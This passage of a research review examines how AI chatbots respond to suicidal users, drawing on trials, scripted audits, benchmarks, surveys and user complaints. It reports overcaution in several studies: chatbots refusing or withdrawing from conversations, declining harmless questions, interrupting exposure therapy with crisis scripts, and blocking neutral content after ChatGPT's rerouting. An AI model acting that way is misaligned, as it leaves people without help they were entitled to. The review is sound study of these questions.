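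Because of the same gap in the design, the trial doesn't show that correcting beliefs about the police led more people to use services. Asking people to be honest about whether they will seek help may itself prompt some to do so, whatever the replies say. Jaroszewski and colleagues also found no sign that looking at a particular worry, or at more of them, made people more likely to use a service. The most common worries among reluctant users were that they just wanted to chat (53%), that they did not want the police called (42.5%) and that their thoughts were too intense (31%). Users tapped a worry on the menu to read the reply to it, so some of these choices may reflect curiosity.

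The result is also limited because users reported their own behaviour, and those at high risk were slightly less likely to answer the follow-up. Morris, one of the three researchers, co-founded Koko and so had a stake in the result. Users who had told Koko that it had flagged them by mistake were almost as likely as other users to report using a crisis service afterwards (41%). Jaroszewski and colleagues take this as a hint that some of them had denied a real crisis. If so, they hid it from an anonymous app that could not send anyone to their home. Alternatively, users may have said yes to please the bot, which would make the main result less reliable too.

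Van der Burgt and colleagues tried a version of the idea on the Dutch helpline's website, and it did not change behaviour. They recruited people with severe suicidal thoughts who were reluctant to make contact, and 772 completed the trial. Everyone chose a reason for their reluctance from a list. Half then read a reply written for that reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, and the other half read the usual general advice. The link to the helpline was clicked by 33.1% of those who read a tailored reply and 35.7% of those who read the general advice, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tailored replies did raise people's stated likelihood of making contact later, from 2.55 to 2.78 on a five-point scale. Nepal and colleagues note the same pattern in other efforts to promote help-seeking, which have improved attitudes but not, on average,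 behaviour.

The Dutch trial is the stricter test of the replies themselves, because both groups had named their reason for holding back and the website recorded the clicks. But it measured only the first few minutes, while Koko's users had a median of 11 hours. The Dutch list also had no option about police or hospital. Its most common choice was that one's problems were not serious enough, which Koko had deliberately left out because a bot cannot determine whether a person is wrong about that. So the evidence that easing fear of the police helps still comes only from Koko's trial, which tested several changes together and found a modest effect.

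One result in the Dutch trial suggests a simpler improvement. Over a third of the reluctant people who got only the standard advice clicked through, compared with fewer than a tenth of ordinary test-takers who reach the contact page. The volunteers may have been more open to help than most visitors. They also had to choose between two buttons at the end, "exit" and "helpline", which may get more people to the helpline than a number they can scroll past.

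Chatbots rarely ask users why they are declining help. A company that wanted to change this could borrow Koko's menu, but it should be wary of the reassurance about the police. Koko's figure of "less than one percent" is roughly right for all callers, but Koko gave it to people its software had flagged as in danger, some of whom had a suicide plan. For callers whom a 988 counsellor judges to be at imminent risk, the chance of a rescue without consent is closer to one in four or five. It would be more accurate to tell users that helplines seldom send anyone, and that they are much more likely to if a caller is about to act and will not agree to a way of staying safe. Neither trial tested whether such a message would reassure people or teach them what to hide.

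## Scripted tests of how chatbots respond to suicidal users

The Koko and Dutch trials measured how people respond to a referral. The claim about concealment also depends on chatbots reacting strongly when a user mentions suicide. Researchers can test this without involving anyone at risk by sending chatbots messages written to sound like a suicidal user's and studying the replies.

### Ten refusals and a change of subject

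In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran the audit that bears most directly on the claim. They held 150 scripted conversations with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies, 2,550 in all. Each conversation opened with one of 15 statements that clinicians had adapted from a standard scale of suicide risk. Five expressed a passive wish to be dead, five active thoughts of suicide, and five an intention to act.

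When a reply contained a referral, the scripted user politely declined it, for example by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. The user kept declining, up to ten times, until a reply contained no referral. The user then asked to talk about something else and sent ten lines about medieval history, whatever the chatbot replied, so that the researchers could see whether it returned to the subject of help.

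The main measure, persistence, counted how many times in a row a chatbot answered a user's refusal with another referral. A referral was any pointer to a person or service outside the conversation, even a passing mention that a crisis line exists. One language model labeled whether each reply contained a referral during the conversation, and another later coded all the replies for referrals and other content. Their referral labels matched for 98.6% of replies. The second model's labels matched a human rater's on 91% of judgments about a sample of 100 replies.

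### After the first refusal

In 99.7% of conversations, the chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply, and nearly all of these referrals named a specific service. About 73% of first replies also asked about the user's safety.

The chatbots differed in how long they kept recommending outside help after the user refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 refusals out of a possible ten, so it almost always stopped after the first. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations, while 27% of all conversations still contained a referral after the tenth refusal. Companies' flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent.

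The table shows seven of the chatbots. The first and last columns give percentages of conversations, and the middle two give percentages of replies after the user began refusing.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Asked about safety | Offered to keep talking | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 99.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
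| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 91.3% | 11.0% | 26.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 66.0% | 97.0% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 20.7% | 99.2% | 94.6% | 54.7% |
| ChatGPT default model (OpenAI) | 0.0% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 0.0% | 83.5% | 97.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

A chatbot can stop repeating a referral and still check on the user's safety. Claude Opus 5.5 immediately dropped the referral but asked about the user's safety in every reply, and in three-quarters of conversations it mentioned outside help again after the topic changed to castles. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always repeated the referral but rarely asked whether the user was safe.

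Chatbots rarely asked why the user was refusing help. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, 173 (2.0%) asked what was getting in the way. Most of the chatbots in the audit either repeated the recommendation or stopped making it. Such a question, like Koko's menu of worries, gives users a chance to say that they are afraid of the police or a locked ward.

Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Nepal and colleagues consider this the opposite of what suicide prevention training teaches lay people, which is to connect the person with help rather than try to provide it themselves. The finding depends on a difficult judgment, though. Other language models coded the same sample of 200 replies, and Claude Opus 5 marked this behaviour in 14.5% of them, compared with 35% for the study's own judge.

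### How heavy is the typical response?

In these tests, the chatbots almost always gave suicidal users a helpline number, but stronger interventions varied by product. None of the chatbots routinely used a hard stop, and 14 of the 17 usually offered to keep talking. The two Gemini Flash models and Grok 4.7 came closest to the scripted treatment that critics describe, since they kept referring users elsewhere and seldom offered to continue the conversation. Even so, Nepal and colleagues found no two identical replies among the 1,491 that Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote in answer to refusals, so it was not pasting in a fixed text. Of the study's 41,450 replies, 44 (about one in a thousand) came back empty without having hit the length limit, which might feel like a hard stop to a user in distress.

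Some chatbots also kept asking about the user's safety after the user had changed the subject. GPT-5.6 Luna did this in 91% of its replies after the change, and GPT-6 Luna, the next version, did it in 54%. A person who regretted having mentioned suicide would find it hard to get back to an ordinary conversation, and might not mention it again.

In all five pairs that the researchers compared, the newer version persisted less than its predecessor after users refused help. The average number of refusals it persisted through fell by about half in OpenAI's two pairs and only slightly for Gemini Flash, while both Claude models started near zero. Nobody outside the companies knows why the newer versions persist less. People who think repeated referrals drive users into silence would call this progress, but Nepal and colleagues find it hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal. They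 conclude that nobody should assume a newer version is safer without testing it.

The severity of the disclosure made less difference than the choice of chatbot. On average, the chatbots sustained 3.0 refusals after a passive wish to be dead and 4.3 after a stated intention to act. A user therefore gains little in the conversation itself by playing down an intention as a vague wish. On crisis lines, however, admitting an intention to act makes a rescue without consent far more likely.

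Nepal and colleagues did not test the parts of a crisis policy that people are most likely to fear. They tested the models without the consumer apps' banners and human reviewers, so a Claude user, for instance, might still see a helpline number after the model had stopped giving one. They also did not test alerts, which would require accounts with a linked parent or a trusted contact. The audit weakens the claim that chatbots' words are always heavy-handed, but it does not show whether users hold back for fear of what happens outside the conversation.

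### Withdrawal by the chatbot

Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found something closer to what the critics describe. The researchers, from Sentio University and the safety research organisation UL Research Institutes, tested OLMo-2-32b, a model whose code and training data are public. They asked 43 therapists and trainees to play five fictional clients. In each conversation, the client disclosed seven risk factors one at a time, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a stay in a psychiatric hospital. After every reply, the therapist marked whether the model had acknowledged the risk, shown empathy, suggested help and invited the client to say more.

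The model nearly always showed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but it invited further conversation in only 14% of its 829 replies. Invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When the client mentioned past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% for a first disclosure and 0.8% for a seventh. Judd and colleagues describe this as withdrawal and warn that it could feel like rejection to someone who had turned to a chatbot to avoid being judged.

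It is unclear whether the accumulating risk caused the drop in invitations. Every message added a risk factor, so the seventh message was both the riskiest and the last, and the test included no harmless conversation of the same length for comparison. The model may issue fewer invitations as any conversation gets longer. It also became more likely to acknowledge the risk explicitly as the user disclosed more, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it was backing away from the subject.

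The results differ greatly from those of the 2026 audit, partly because of the method. Nepal and colleagues counted a phrase such as "I'm here" as an offer to continue, and their scripted user kept asking to go on talking. Judd's therapists looked for openness to discussing the risk itself. OLMo-2-32b is also much weaker than the models people now use, and performs similarly to GPT-4o mini on academic tests. The study shows that a model can be warm and still shut down a conversation, but its 14% figure should not be applied to today's chatbots.

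Outright refusals seem to be uncommon. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental health conversations from a larger OpenAI medical benchmark and found measurable refusal behaviour in two of the models. John Torous, one of the researchers, had told Crisis Now that chatbots usually send a suicidal person elsewhere. That is compatible with the finding, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line without refusing to talk.

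Saltz and Leibowicz warn in a primer that cutting someone off in a crisis may itself be harmful. The primer is sometimes cited against hard stops, but they did not test how often hard stops happen or how they affect users. The warning is reasonable, and people with experience of suicidal crises helped to shape the project, but it is not a research finding. It was one of the assumptions they started from when planning a workshop, held in March 2026 at OpenAI's New York offices for more than 50 people from AI companies, mental health organisations and elsewhere. Partnership on AI, which published the primer, lists six common kinds of response that companies are trying, from crisis line referrals to calming exercises.

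### Crisis responses where they do not belong

A crisis response can also do harm when there is no crisis. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, studied this in prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The patient relives the traumatic memory aloud and stays with the distress to learn that it is bearable. A therapist who interrupts to soothe the patient defeats the purpose.

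The researchers gave four models 250 moments from simulated sessions, and three other models judged the replies. The models' most common fault was interrupting the exercise by directing the patient's attention back to the room and their breathing. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite sometimes mistook a memory for a current emergency, and told a patient who was recalling a hostage situation to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene. In 274 flagged cases, the models recommended crisis lines or emergency services during a controlled exercise. The 274 cases appear to be judges' verdicts rather than separate replies, so one bad reply may be counted up to three times.

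Suhas and colleagues attribute the fault to safety training, which rewards models for being reassuring and cautious in general. But they did not compare any model with a version that lacked this training, so they cannot separate its effect from that of a model's size or general ability. Their results suggest that the fault is avoidable, since Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the four models, accounted for only two of the 274 cases. The most dramatic figures show quality collapsing when the patient was at imminent risk, but they come from just six scenarios, and the judges often disagreed about whether a reply was appropriate.

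The study is relevant to concealment because it shows false positives. A patient who describes an old assault and gets a hotline number may conclude that painful subjects trigger a crisis response. Nobody has measured whether such patients say less afterwards.

### Tests that find too little escalation

Most other evaluations fault chatbots for the opposite reason. Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, reviewed 29 papers from 2020 through 2025. Chatbots were generally good at empathy, but they did not assess risk on their own initiative and often referred the user to a crisis line or a professional only after several messages. They did worst when the disclosure was ambiguous or the risk was moderate.

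Some of these findings are out of date. The review found no chatbot that advised users, unprompted, to limit their access to things they could use to harm themselves, such as medication or firearms. By September 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna was giving similar advice in 97% of its replies after a refusal, although Grok 4.7 never did. Nepal's audit also did not find the delay in referring users, but every conversation in it opened with a plain statement about wanting to die.

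Even newer models still respond poorly to indirect statements. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between chatbots and teenagers aged 13 to 17. Its 18 chatbots included some that Nepal did not test, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and another language model played the teenager, adapting its messages to the chatbot's replies. The researchers could copy a conversation at a chosen point and continue each copy differently, with the teenager accepting help in one and declining it in another.

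The chatbots failed to respond adequately to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases. When Mock and colleagues told the chatbots that the user was a teenager and instructed them to put safety first, the overall failure rate across 22 criteria fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, but the rate for indirect suicide risk stayed at 52%. These rates are higher than they would be for single conversations, because a chatbot failed a scenario if it went wrong in any version of it. A language model scored the replies, and its ratings agreed only moderately with the clinicians' where a criterion applied to a reply.

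A benchmark by Mpathic, a Seattle company, showed a similar pattern. Fifty clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when risk was subtle or built up slowly. Trained clinicians scored the replies, so the result depends less on software judging software. GeekWire reports that Mpathic also works for the developers of such models, which gives the company a commercial interest in the subject.

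Chatbots respond most reliably to people who say outright that they want to die, and much less reliably to people who hint at it. If users dislike the response, those who speak plainly have the most reason to start hinting, which chatbots are worst at recognizing.

*DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one action that the clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular service. Most of these replies offered some other route to help. TIME apparently covered the same study under the headline "AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis" (Nix, 2026), but leaving out one of several recommended steps is a much smaller failing than giving no help.

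These tests sometimes fail chatbots for the restraint that critics of heavy policies ask for. Mock and colleagues read the reasoning that some models record before replying. In 6% of cases, the reasoning identified a risk but included a decision to skip or postpone a step that the criteria required, almost always because the teenager had already refused it. The automated judge marked 68% of those replies as failures. A simulation cannot show whether such a reply neglects a teenager in danger or keeps one in the conversation, because that depends on what a real teenager would do next.

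### Twenty thousand conversations with real users

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited what people actually typed to Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six researchers, including the lead, work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, and the other two work at universities.

The chatbot Ash can recommend a crisis line, and a separate detector scans the user's messages and can display a banner with crisis resources. The banner does not interrupt the conversation, so a user can mention a past suicide attempt, see the banner and carry on talking.

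The researchers sampled 10,000 conversations each from September and December 2025. A language model flagged 800 that might involve suicide or self-harm, of which the detector had already caught 456. Psychologists reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80. The three misses all involved self-harm without suicidal intent, and one of those users commented that the urge had passed after talking to Ash.

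Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that three misses in 20,000 is a minimum. The psychologists did not review the roughly 19,200 conversations that the language model had not flagged. For the December batch, the researchers also limited review to conversations the model had flagged in at least three of four passes, instead of one. They did not measure false positives, so the audit does not show how many people saw a crisis banner without needing it.

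Results in the same paper suggest that Ash is safer partly because it is more cautious. The researchers put 30 questions about suicide to Ash and to three versions of GPT-5. On questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, the GPT models answered directly every time, while Ash did so 5% of the time. On low-risk questions, Ash answered directly 27% of the time, compared with about 90% for the others. Stamatis and colleagues treat Ash's reluctance as a strength, but a person who asked a harmless question and couldn't get a direct answer might disagree.

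These users were real, so some may have concealed suicidal thoughts, and the audit would have counted their conversations as safe.

### What a simulated user cannot do

Fear of consequences kept some soldiers and therapy clients from disclosing suicidal thoughts, but a scripted user has no such fear. The user in Nepal's test disclosed suicidal thoughts in the first message of all 2,550 conversations. Each conversation started afresh, so the chatbot's earlier behavior could not affect whether the user disclosed them.

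Simulated users also stay until the script ends. Suppose each repeated referral led one in ten of the remaining real users to close the app. After ten repetitions only about 35% would still be there, but a scripted test would count all ten referrals as delivered to everyone. The chatbot that scored highest for persistence might then reach the fewest people with its last message. The real rate of leaving could be much lower than one in ten, or could even fall with repetition if people take persistence as a sign of concern. The audits contain no data on how often real users leave.

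Mock and colleagues came closest to simulating concealment, since some of their scripted teenagers hinted, held back details or denied a risk when the chatbot asked. But the researchers assigned the denials in advance, so a teenager scripted to deny would do so whether the chatbot was gentle or alarming. Researchers can use such a test to measure how well a chatbot handles denial, but not whether the chatbot provokes it. A designer could write a simulated user who starts lying after the second referral, but the result would only reflect the designer's guess about how people behave.

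## What chatbot users at risk report and prefer

Real users, unlike scripted ones, can explain why they chose a chatbot and how a crisis response affected them. But they may misremember conversations, and surveys of current users miss anyone who stopped using the chatbot after a bad response.

The most informative study so far is the November 2026 survey by Varadarajan and colleagues. They began with 3.3 million posts from 33 Reddit communities and used software to pick out 2,008 that seemed to mention both AI and severe distress. They read 230 posts closely and turned the recurring themes into survey questions. Then they recruited 202 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the past year, all of them had used a chatbot for emotional support and had mental health problems. About half (104) had experienced suicidal thoughts, and 21 had stayed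 in a psychiatric ward.

### Confiding in software while in treatment

Of the 202 participants, 71.3% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, so most already had some care. The most common reason for using a chatbot was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62.4%), followed by fear of judgment or misunderstanding (53.0%). Far fewer participants chose the cost of professional help (30.7%) or the wait for it (29.2%).

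A smaller group, 21.3%, were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One wrote that nobody could look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease, if they went into hospital. Unlike Blanchard's therapy clients, few chatbot users put such fears first. About 12 people (5.9%) named fear or distrust of the health system as their most important reason for using AI, while 49.0% named an interpersonal reason. The list offered four interpersonal reasons and two about fear or distrust, which explains some of the gap but can't explain all of it.

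If these users are typical, alerting a relative threatens the reason most of them turned to a chatbot, but giving them a helpline number does not.

Participants also wanted both crisis detection and confidentiality, which are hard to combine. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the importance of a chatbot noticing when they are in crisis at 4.16 on average. But of the 93 people who said a chatbot had promised them confidentiality and judged whether it should, 69.9% approved. A company whose staff review flagged conversations can't honestly let its chatbot make that promise, and users who believed it would feel most betrayed by an alert. A chatbot can detect crises and still be open about the limits of privacy, which participants rated at 4.34, though this openness may discourage some people from disclosing suicidal thoughts.

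### Less support for escalation among people at higher risk

Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six ways a chatbot could respond to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves and that part of them wants to do it. In three of the responses, the chatbot refers the person to help elsewhere. In the other three, it engages with the person first.

| Refer or hand over | Engage first |
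|---|---|
| Show standard crisis resources at once, before continuing | Ask a few questions about safety and context, then give tailored resources |
| Acknowledge what the person said, then show standard crisis resources | Ask what kind of help the person wants, and stay present while offering options |
| Connect the person to a human immediately | Continue the conversation, and give resources only on request or if immediate danger becomes clear |

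The researchers scored each participant's preference for escalation by subtracting the average rank of the three responses that involved referring or handing over from the average rank of the three engage-first responses. Since 1 is the best rank, a positive score means that the participant favoured referring or handing over. Someone who ranked all three of those responses above the engage-first ones would score +3 (an average of 5 minus an average of 2), and the opposite ranking would score −3.

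The average score was +1.30 among participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with any, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. The people a clinician would most want to refer were therefore the least keen on referral.

The score fell to about zero but did not go negative, so people at the highest risk were on average indifferent between the two kinds of response. An average near zero can also hide opposing preferences, and one option did split the whole sample. Connecting the person to a human immediately was the first choice of 21.8% and the last choice of 24.8%. The crisis policy escalated too little for one of the Reddit posters, who asked whether saying something very direct would bring in a human, and whether they could reach one by phone before things got that far.

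The score also combines responses that users may see very differently. One engage-first response ends with tailored resources, so a participant who welcomes a referral as long as the chatbot asks a few questions first would lower the score. The other group includes both a hotline number, which places almost no burden on the user, and an immediate handover. None of the six responses involved alerting a relative or calling the police without the person's agreement. The fall from +1.30 to +0.07 is therefore weak evidence about the responses that people have most reason to fear.

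Participants gave their highest overall ranking to responses that acknowledged the person and then showed standard crisis resources, above responses that showed the same resources without acknowledgment. Most chatbots already do something close to the top-ranked response, and its ranking counts against the idea that a referral in itself drives people away.

There are at least three possible reasons why people at higher risk were less keen on escalation. They may know from experience that referrals lead to a long wait or an unhelpful call. They may fear hospital or the police. Or suicidal distress may make outside help seem pointless, as research on help negation suggests. If bad experiences explain their reluctance, companies should listen to these users and improve their referrals. But if distress explains it, the preference is partly a symptom, and following it would leave people without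 help they might later be glad of. The survey cannot distinguish these reasons. Participants were also judging what was appropriate for an imaginary person, and might accept something different in a crisis of their own.

People at higher risk also reported worse experiences with chatbots. Varadarajan and colleagues asked whether a chatbot had ever encouraged or normalized something harmful, discouraged the participant from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. At least one of these was reported by 44.1% of participants without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% of those with them, and 19 of the 21 who had been in a psychiatric ward. These answers are users' own interpretations, and people in worse health may have more conversations in which these things can happen. Still, a company that replaced referrals with longer conversations, as some of these users might prefer, would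 be relying on the chatbot to help the people who report these harms most often.

### Referrals that people approve of but may not follow

A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support to 89.1% of the participants at some point. The article's text gives the approval rate among them as 97.9%, but its breakdown of the answers shows a lower rate. Of the 178 who judged the practice, 80.3% said a chatbot should do this, 18.0% said it depends on the situation, and 1.7% (three people) said it should not. The breakdown is safer to rely on, though by either figure hardly anyone objected to referrals themselves.

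Many more objected to stock answers. Of all participants, 81.2% had received generic or repetitive replies, and 64.4% of those who judged such replies said a chatbot should not respond that way. People who got them more often also reported worse results from their conversations, such as feeling more alone. Users approve of referrals but may dislike them when a chatbot repeats them through ten refusals, as Gemini 3.7 Flash did in the audit by Nepal and colleagues.

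Although participants approved of suggestions to seek professional or crisis support, those who had received more of them were no more likely to have contacted a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no link) or someone they trusted (0.91) after talking to a chatbot. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were more clearly linked to contacting a trusted person (2.00). They were also more closely linked to contacting a professional than the suggestions of professional support were.

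The survey is too weak to show that chatbots should recommend friends instead of hotlines. A chatbot is more likely to suggest a friend to a user who has mentioned one, and people who have friends to call are more likely to call them. Participants also reported both the suggestions and their own actions from memory, over a whole year, and those who called a friend may remember the suggestion better because they acted on it. The difference between the two kinds of suggestion is harder to dismiss, because participants answered both questions on the same scale in the same part of the survey, so a habit of ticking high answers would have affected both.

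None of the 53 people surveyed by Ajmani and colleagues called a helpline after their conversations with the chatbot, though about 60% took a sound step for someone in crisis, such as using a coping technique, talking to a friend or seeking professional care. One respondent described the chatbot as a bridge that got them through the night until they could call their therapist in the morning. But only four of the 53 had turned to the chatbot with active suicidal thoughts. More than half had never tried a helpline, and only three of those who had tried one said they were likely to use one in a crisis. These people were unlikely to call whatever the chatbot recommended, so the absence of calls does not show that another approach would have worked better than a referral.

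Their accounts also suggest that turning to a friend or relative is not always a good option. For about 40%, the crisis had started with a distressing event in a relationship, such as a bereavement, an affair or a family quarrel. One respondent's only support was the boyfriend they were having trouble with. Another was gay or transgender, had not told friends or family, and lived in an area they described as homophobic. A chatbot could make things worse by choosing a contact for users like these.

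Ajmani and colleagues also interviewed 16 experts, six clinicians and ten advocates for particular communities. The experts wanted chatbots to lead people toward human contact in small steps. A chatbot might ask the user who could support them, or whether there is somewhere they could go the next day. The researchers concluded that a good crisis response reduces the immediate danger and makes the person readier to seek help. Varadarajan and colleagues similarly propose that the chatbot help the user draft a short message to someone they consider safe. Neither team tested its proposal.

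### What it is like to be refused

Some of the strongest complaints come from people whose chatbot stopped engaging with them. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They defined a refusal as any reply that declined to engage in the way the user expected, including a gentle change of subject. Thirteen of the 32 users had received one.

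The survey participants rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, where 4 is neutral. The average rating was 3.64 from users and 4.07 from professionals. Together, the two groups expected the longer-term effects (4.07) to be better than the immediate ones (3.49). These ratings are close to neutral, even though the researchers took most of the examples from complaints in the news and on Reddit.

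In the interviews, one man said he became angry and sad when ChatGPT would not go on talking, and that it felt like losing a friend. Looking back, he thought ChatGPT had been right to tell him to get help and wished he had listened earlier. He said he lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. A woman with a disability saw the same kind of referral as a risk, because calling 988 could bring police to her door for a welfare check. The line had once checked her location, which felt to her like an invasion of privacy. The value of a referral depended partly on what help the user could reach and on their past experiences.

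Two of the interviews bear more directly on concealment. One user had been chatting about how alcohol affected him as he got older when the chatbot said that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He said it no longer seemed to be on his side, and he was unsure what "they" would do with the information. A false positive on a harmless subject had made him suspicious of the company, which is supposed to be the first step by which crisis policies lead users to conceal suicidal thoughts. The woman who feared welfare checks preferred blunt refusals to gentle ones because she could tell from them that something she had written had triggered the system. Someone who wanted to hide their thoughts would need to know this, though knowing it need not lead anyone to hide anything.

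A clinician gave the clearest description of concealment when talking about her own clients. When she has to report a client's suicidal intent, the client often feels betrayed and vows to tell her nothing more, for fear that she will call the police again. She said a therapist can often repair the relationship afterward, but doubted that a chatbot could. Another clinician thought that giving only a crisis number might make people feel the AI was "hanging up on them". Most of the professionals still supported referrals because they thought it too risky to let a chatbot handle a crisis by itself.

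Tang and colleagues interviewed six users, who described shame, anger and distrust. One had switched to another company's chatbot. None described hiding suicidal thoughts from a chatbot after a refusal, but this is weak evidence either way because the sample was small and the refusals often concerned other subjects.

*Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), an article on Speaking of Suicide by Stacey Freedenthal, a social worker who specializes in suicide, quotes a woman who had lost her partner to suicide. She credited her survival partly to being able to tell ChatGPT openly that she was suicidal without anyone calling the police. A reader commented below the article that he had confided in his family until they called the police on him. He then tried Gemini, which only gave him a hotline number. Both valued being able to speak without triggering an intervention, but Gemini's response, though it carried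 no such threat, left him feeling that he had nowhere to turn.

Freedenthal worries that treating suicide as a forbidden topic encourages secrecy. This is her professional judgment, and she does not cite a study of chatbot users. She also suspects that people disclose suicidal thoughts more readily to a chatbot than to a person, but she lists this as an open question.

### Complaints about ChatGPT's rerouting in 2025

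In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that moved sensitive conversations in ChatGPT to a different model. If users at risk react strongly to heavier crisis policies, they might be expected to react to this change. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system worked message by message and that the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. OpenAI had first presented the idea as a safeguard for acute distress, but The Decoder reported that Turley's statement extended it to sensitive or emotional topics in general.

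ChatGPT subscribers objected that they were paying for one model and getting another. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, they could not turn off the switching, and it was often unclear when it had happened. One complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". The Decoder reported complaints from neurodivergent users and people under stress, who had used ChatGPT to organize their thoughts and get through the day. They said they were now getting more blocked content and overcautious replies to neutral statements.

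Nobody seems to have studied the reaction to the rerouting itself, and research on users' wider discontent that summer and autumn can mislead. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) analyses posts in the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. In the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, at least 406 of 1,332 complaints (30.5%) involved emotional use of the chatbot, although such use made up only about 1.8% of all use. The complaints show how attached some users were to the older model, but they came weeks before the rerouting began, and many people missed the old model's personality rather than objecting to a safety measure. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), another study of Reddit, paraphrases one complaint that is more relevant, from a user who said that new safety updates were blocking conversations they had held safely for months.

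Public complaints are also poor evidence of concealment, since the people making them are talking openly about what they want to discuss. Those who reacted by saying less would not show up on a forum. A company can respond only to the complaints it sees. OpenAI responded in October 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of care for mental health and announced a version that would let users give it a warmer personality again, according to the timeline in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026).

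### The hypothesis of "abrupt refusal secondary harm"

Some of these users describe what Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, named "abrupt refusal secondary harm", the psychological harm a chatbot causes when its safety rules end an emotional conversation without any transition. They call it secondary because it comes from the protective measure rather than from the original distress.

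In the proposed mechanism, a user confides in a chatbot that responds warmly and comes to feel safe with it. A safety rule then replaces the warm responses with a scripted message. The user experiences this as rejection, perhaps at the worst moment, and feels ashamed or abandoned. Ni and Yang argue that the user may then trust the chatbot less, stop using it, or become less willing to seek help from people. They base this argument on attachment theory, which holds that early bonds shape how people respond to closeness and loss, and on the rule that therapists must not abandon a client without preparation.

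Users who feel rejected keep quiet because speaking has already hurt them, whereas Blanchard's clients described a fear of consequences. Promising never to call the police would therefore do nothing for someone who feels rejected, and a kinder tone would do little for someone who fears being put in a locked ward.

Ni and Yang say they offer a concept and a design hypothesis, not evidence. Their main illustration is one anonymous post on the Chinese social network RedNote, by a user who had felt complete empathy from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted. They cannot tell how often this happens or how much of the distress preceded the warning. Their account of current practice is also out of date, at least for the largest companies. They describe systems that end the dialogue and redirect the user, but few of the chatbots Nepal and colleagues tested did this.

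Their alternative, the "Compassionate Completion Standard", replaces the sudden stop with a series of stages:

1. The chatbot explains early on that it has safety rules, before any crisis arises.
2. When it detects a risk, it slows the conversation instead of ending it, and acknowledges the person's feelings.
3. It explains in ordinary language which limit applies, and makes clear that the limit comes from its own design and is not the user's fault.
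4. It offers two to four safe options, such as a calming exercise, a message to a trusted person or a planned call to a helpline, and asks what makes reaching out difficult.
5. It helps the person prepare the chosen step, checks that the plan suits them, and leaves the way open for them to come back.

Participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' study ranked acknowledgment followed by resources above resources alone. The Koko and Dutch trials asked reluctant users what was holding them back. The trials gave mixed results on whether this led more people to seek help, and neither measured whether people became more open.

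The first stage could even undermine the later ones. Ford's trial of confidentiality promises suggests that hearing about exceptions can discourage some people. A chatbot that says at the start that some topics trigger special rules may reassure some users but teach others which topics to avoid.

Ni and Yang acknowledge that a gentler, longer process also carries a risk, because it keeps a person in danger talking to software for longer, and chatbots can drift into bad advice over a long conversation. They call for randomized trials to measure both this risk and the benefits. Ni founded a company that explores how humans interact with AI in education and mental health, though the paper does not promote a product. The hypothesis is reasonable and worth testing, but a company that adopted the stages today would be relying on an analogy with therapy.

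### No direct test found

Searches of preprints from 2025 onward found no experiment or chat log analysis that measured whether a chatbot's crisis response changes what the user discloses afterward. Such a study may exist in medical journals, which the searches did not cover, but the surveys and interviews above cannot replace it.

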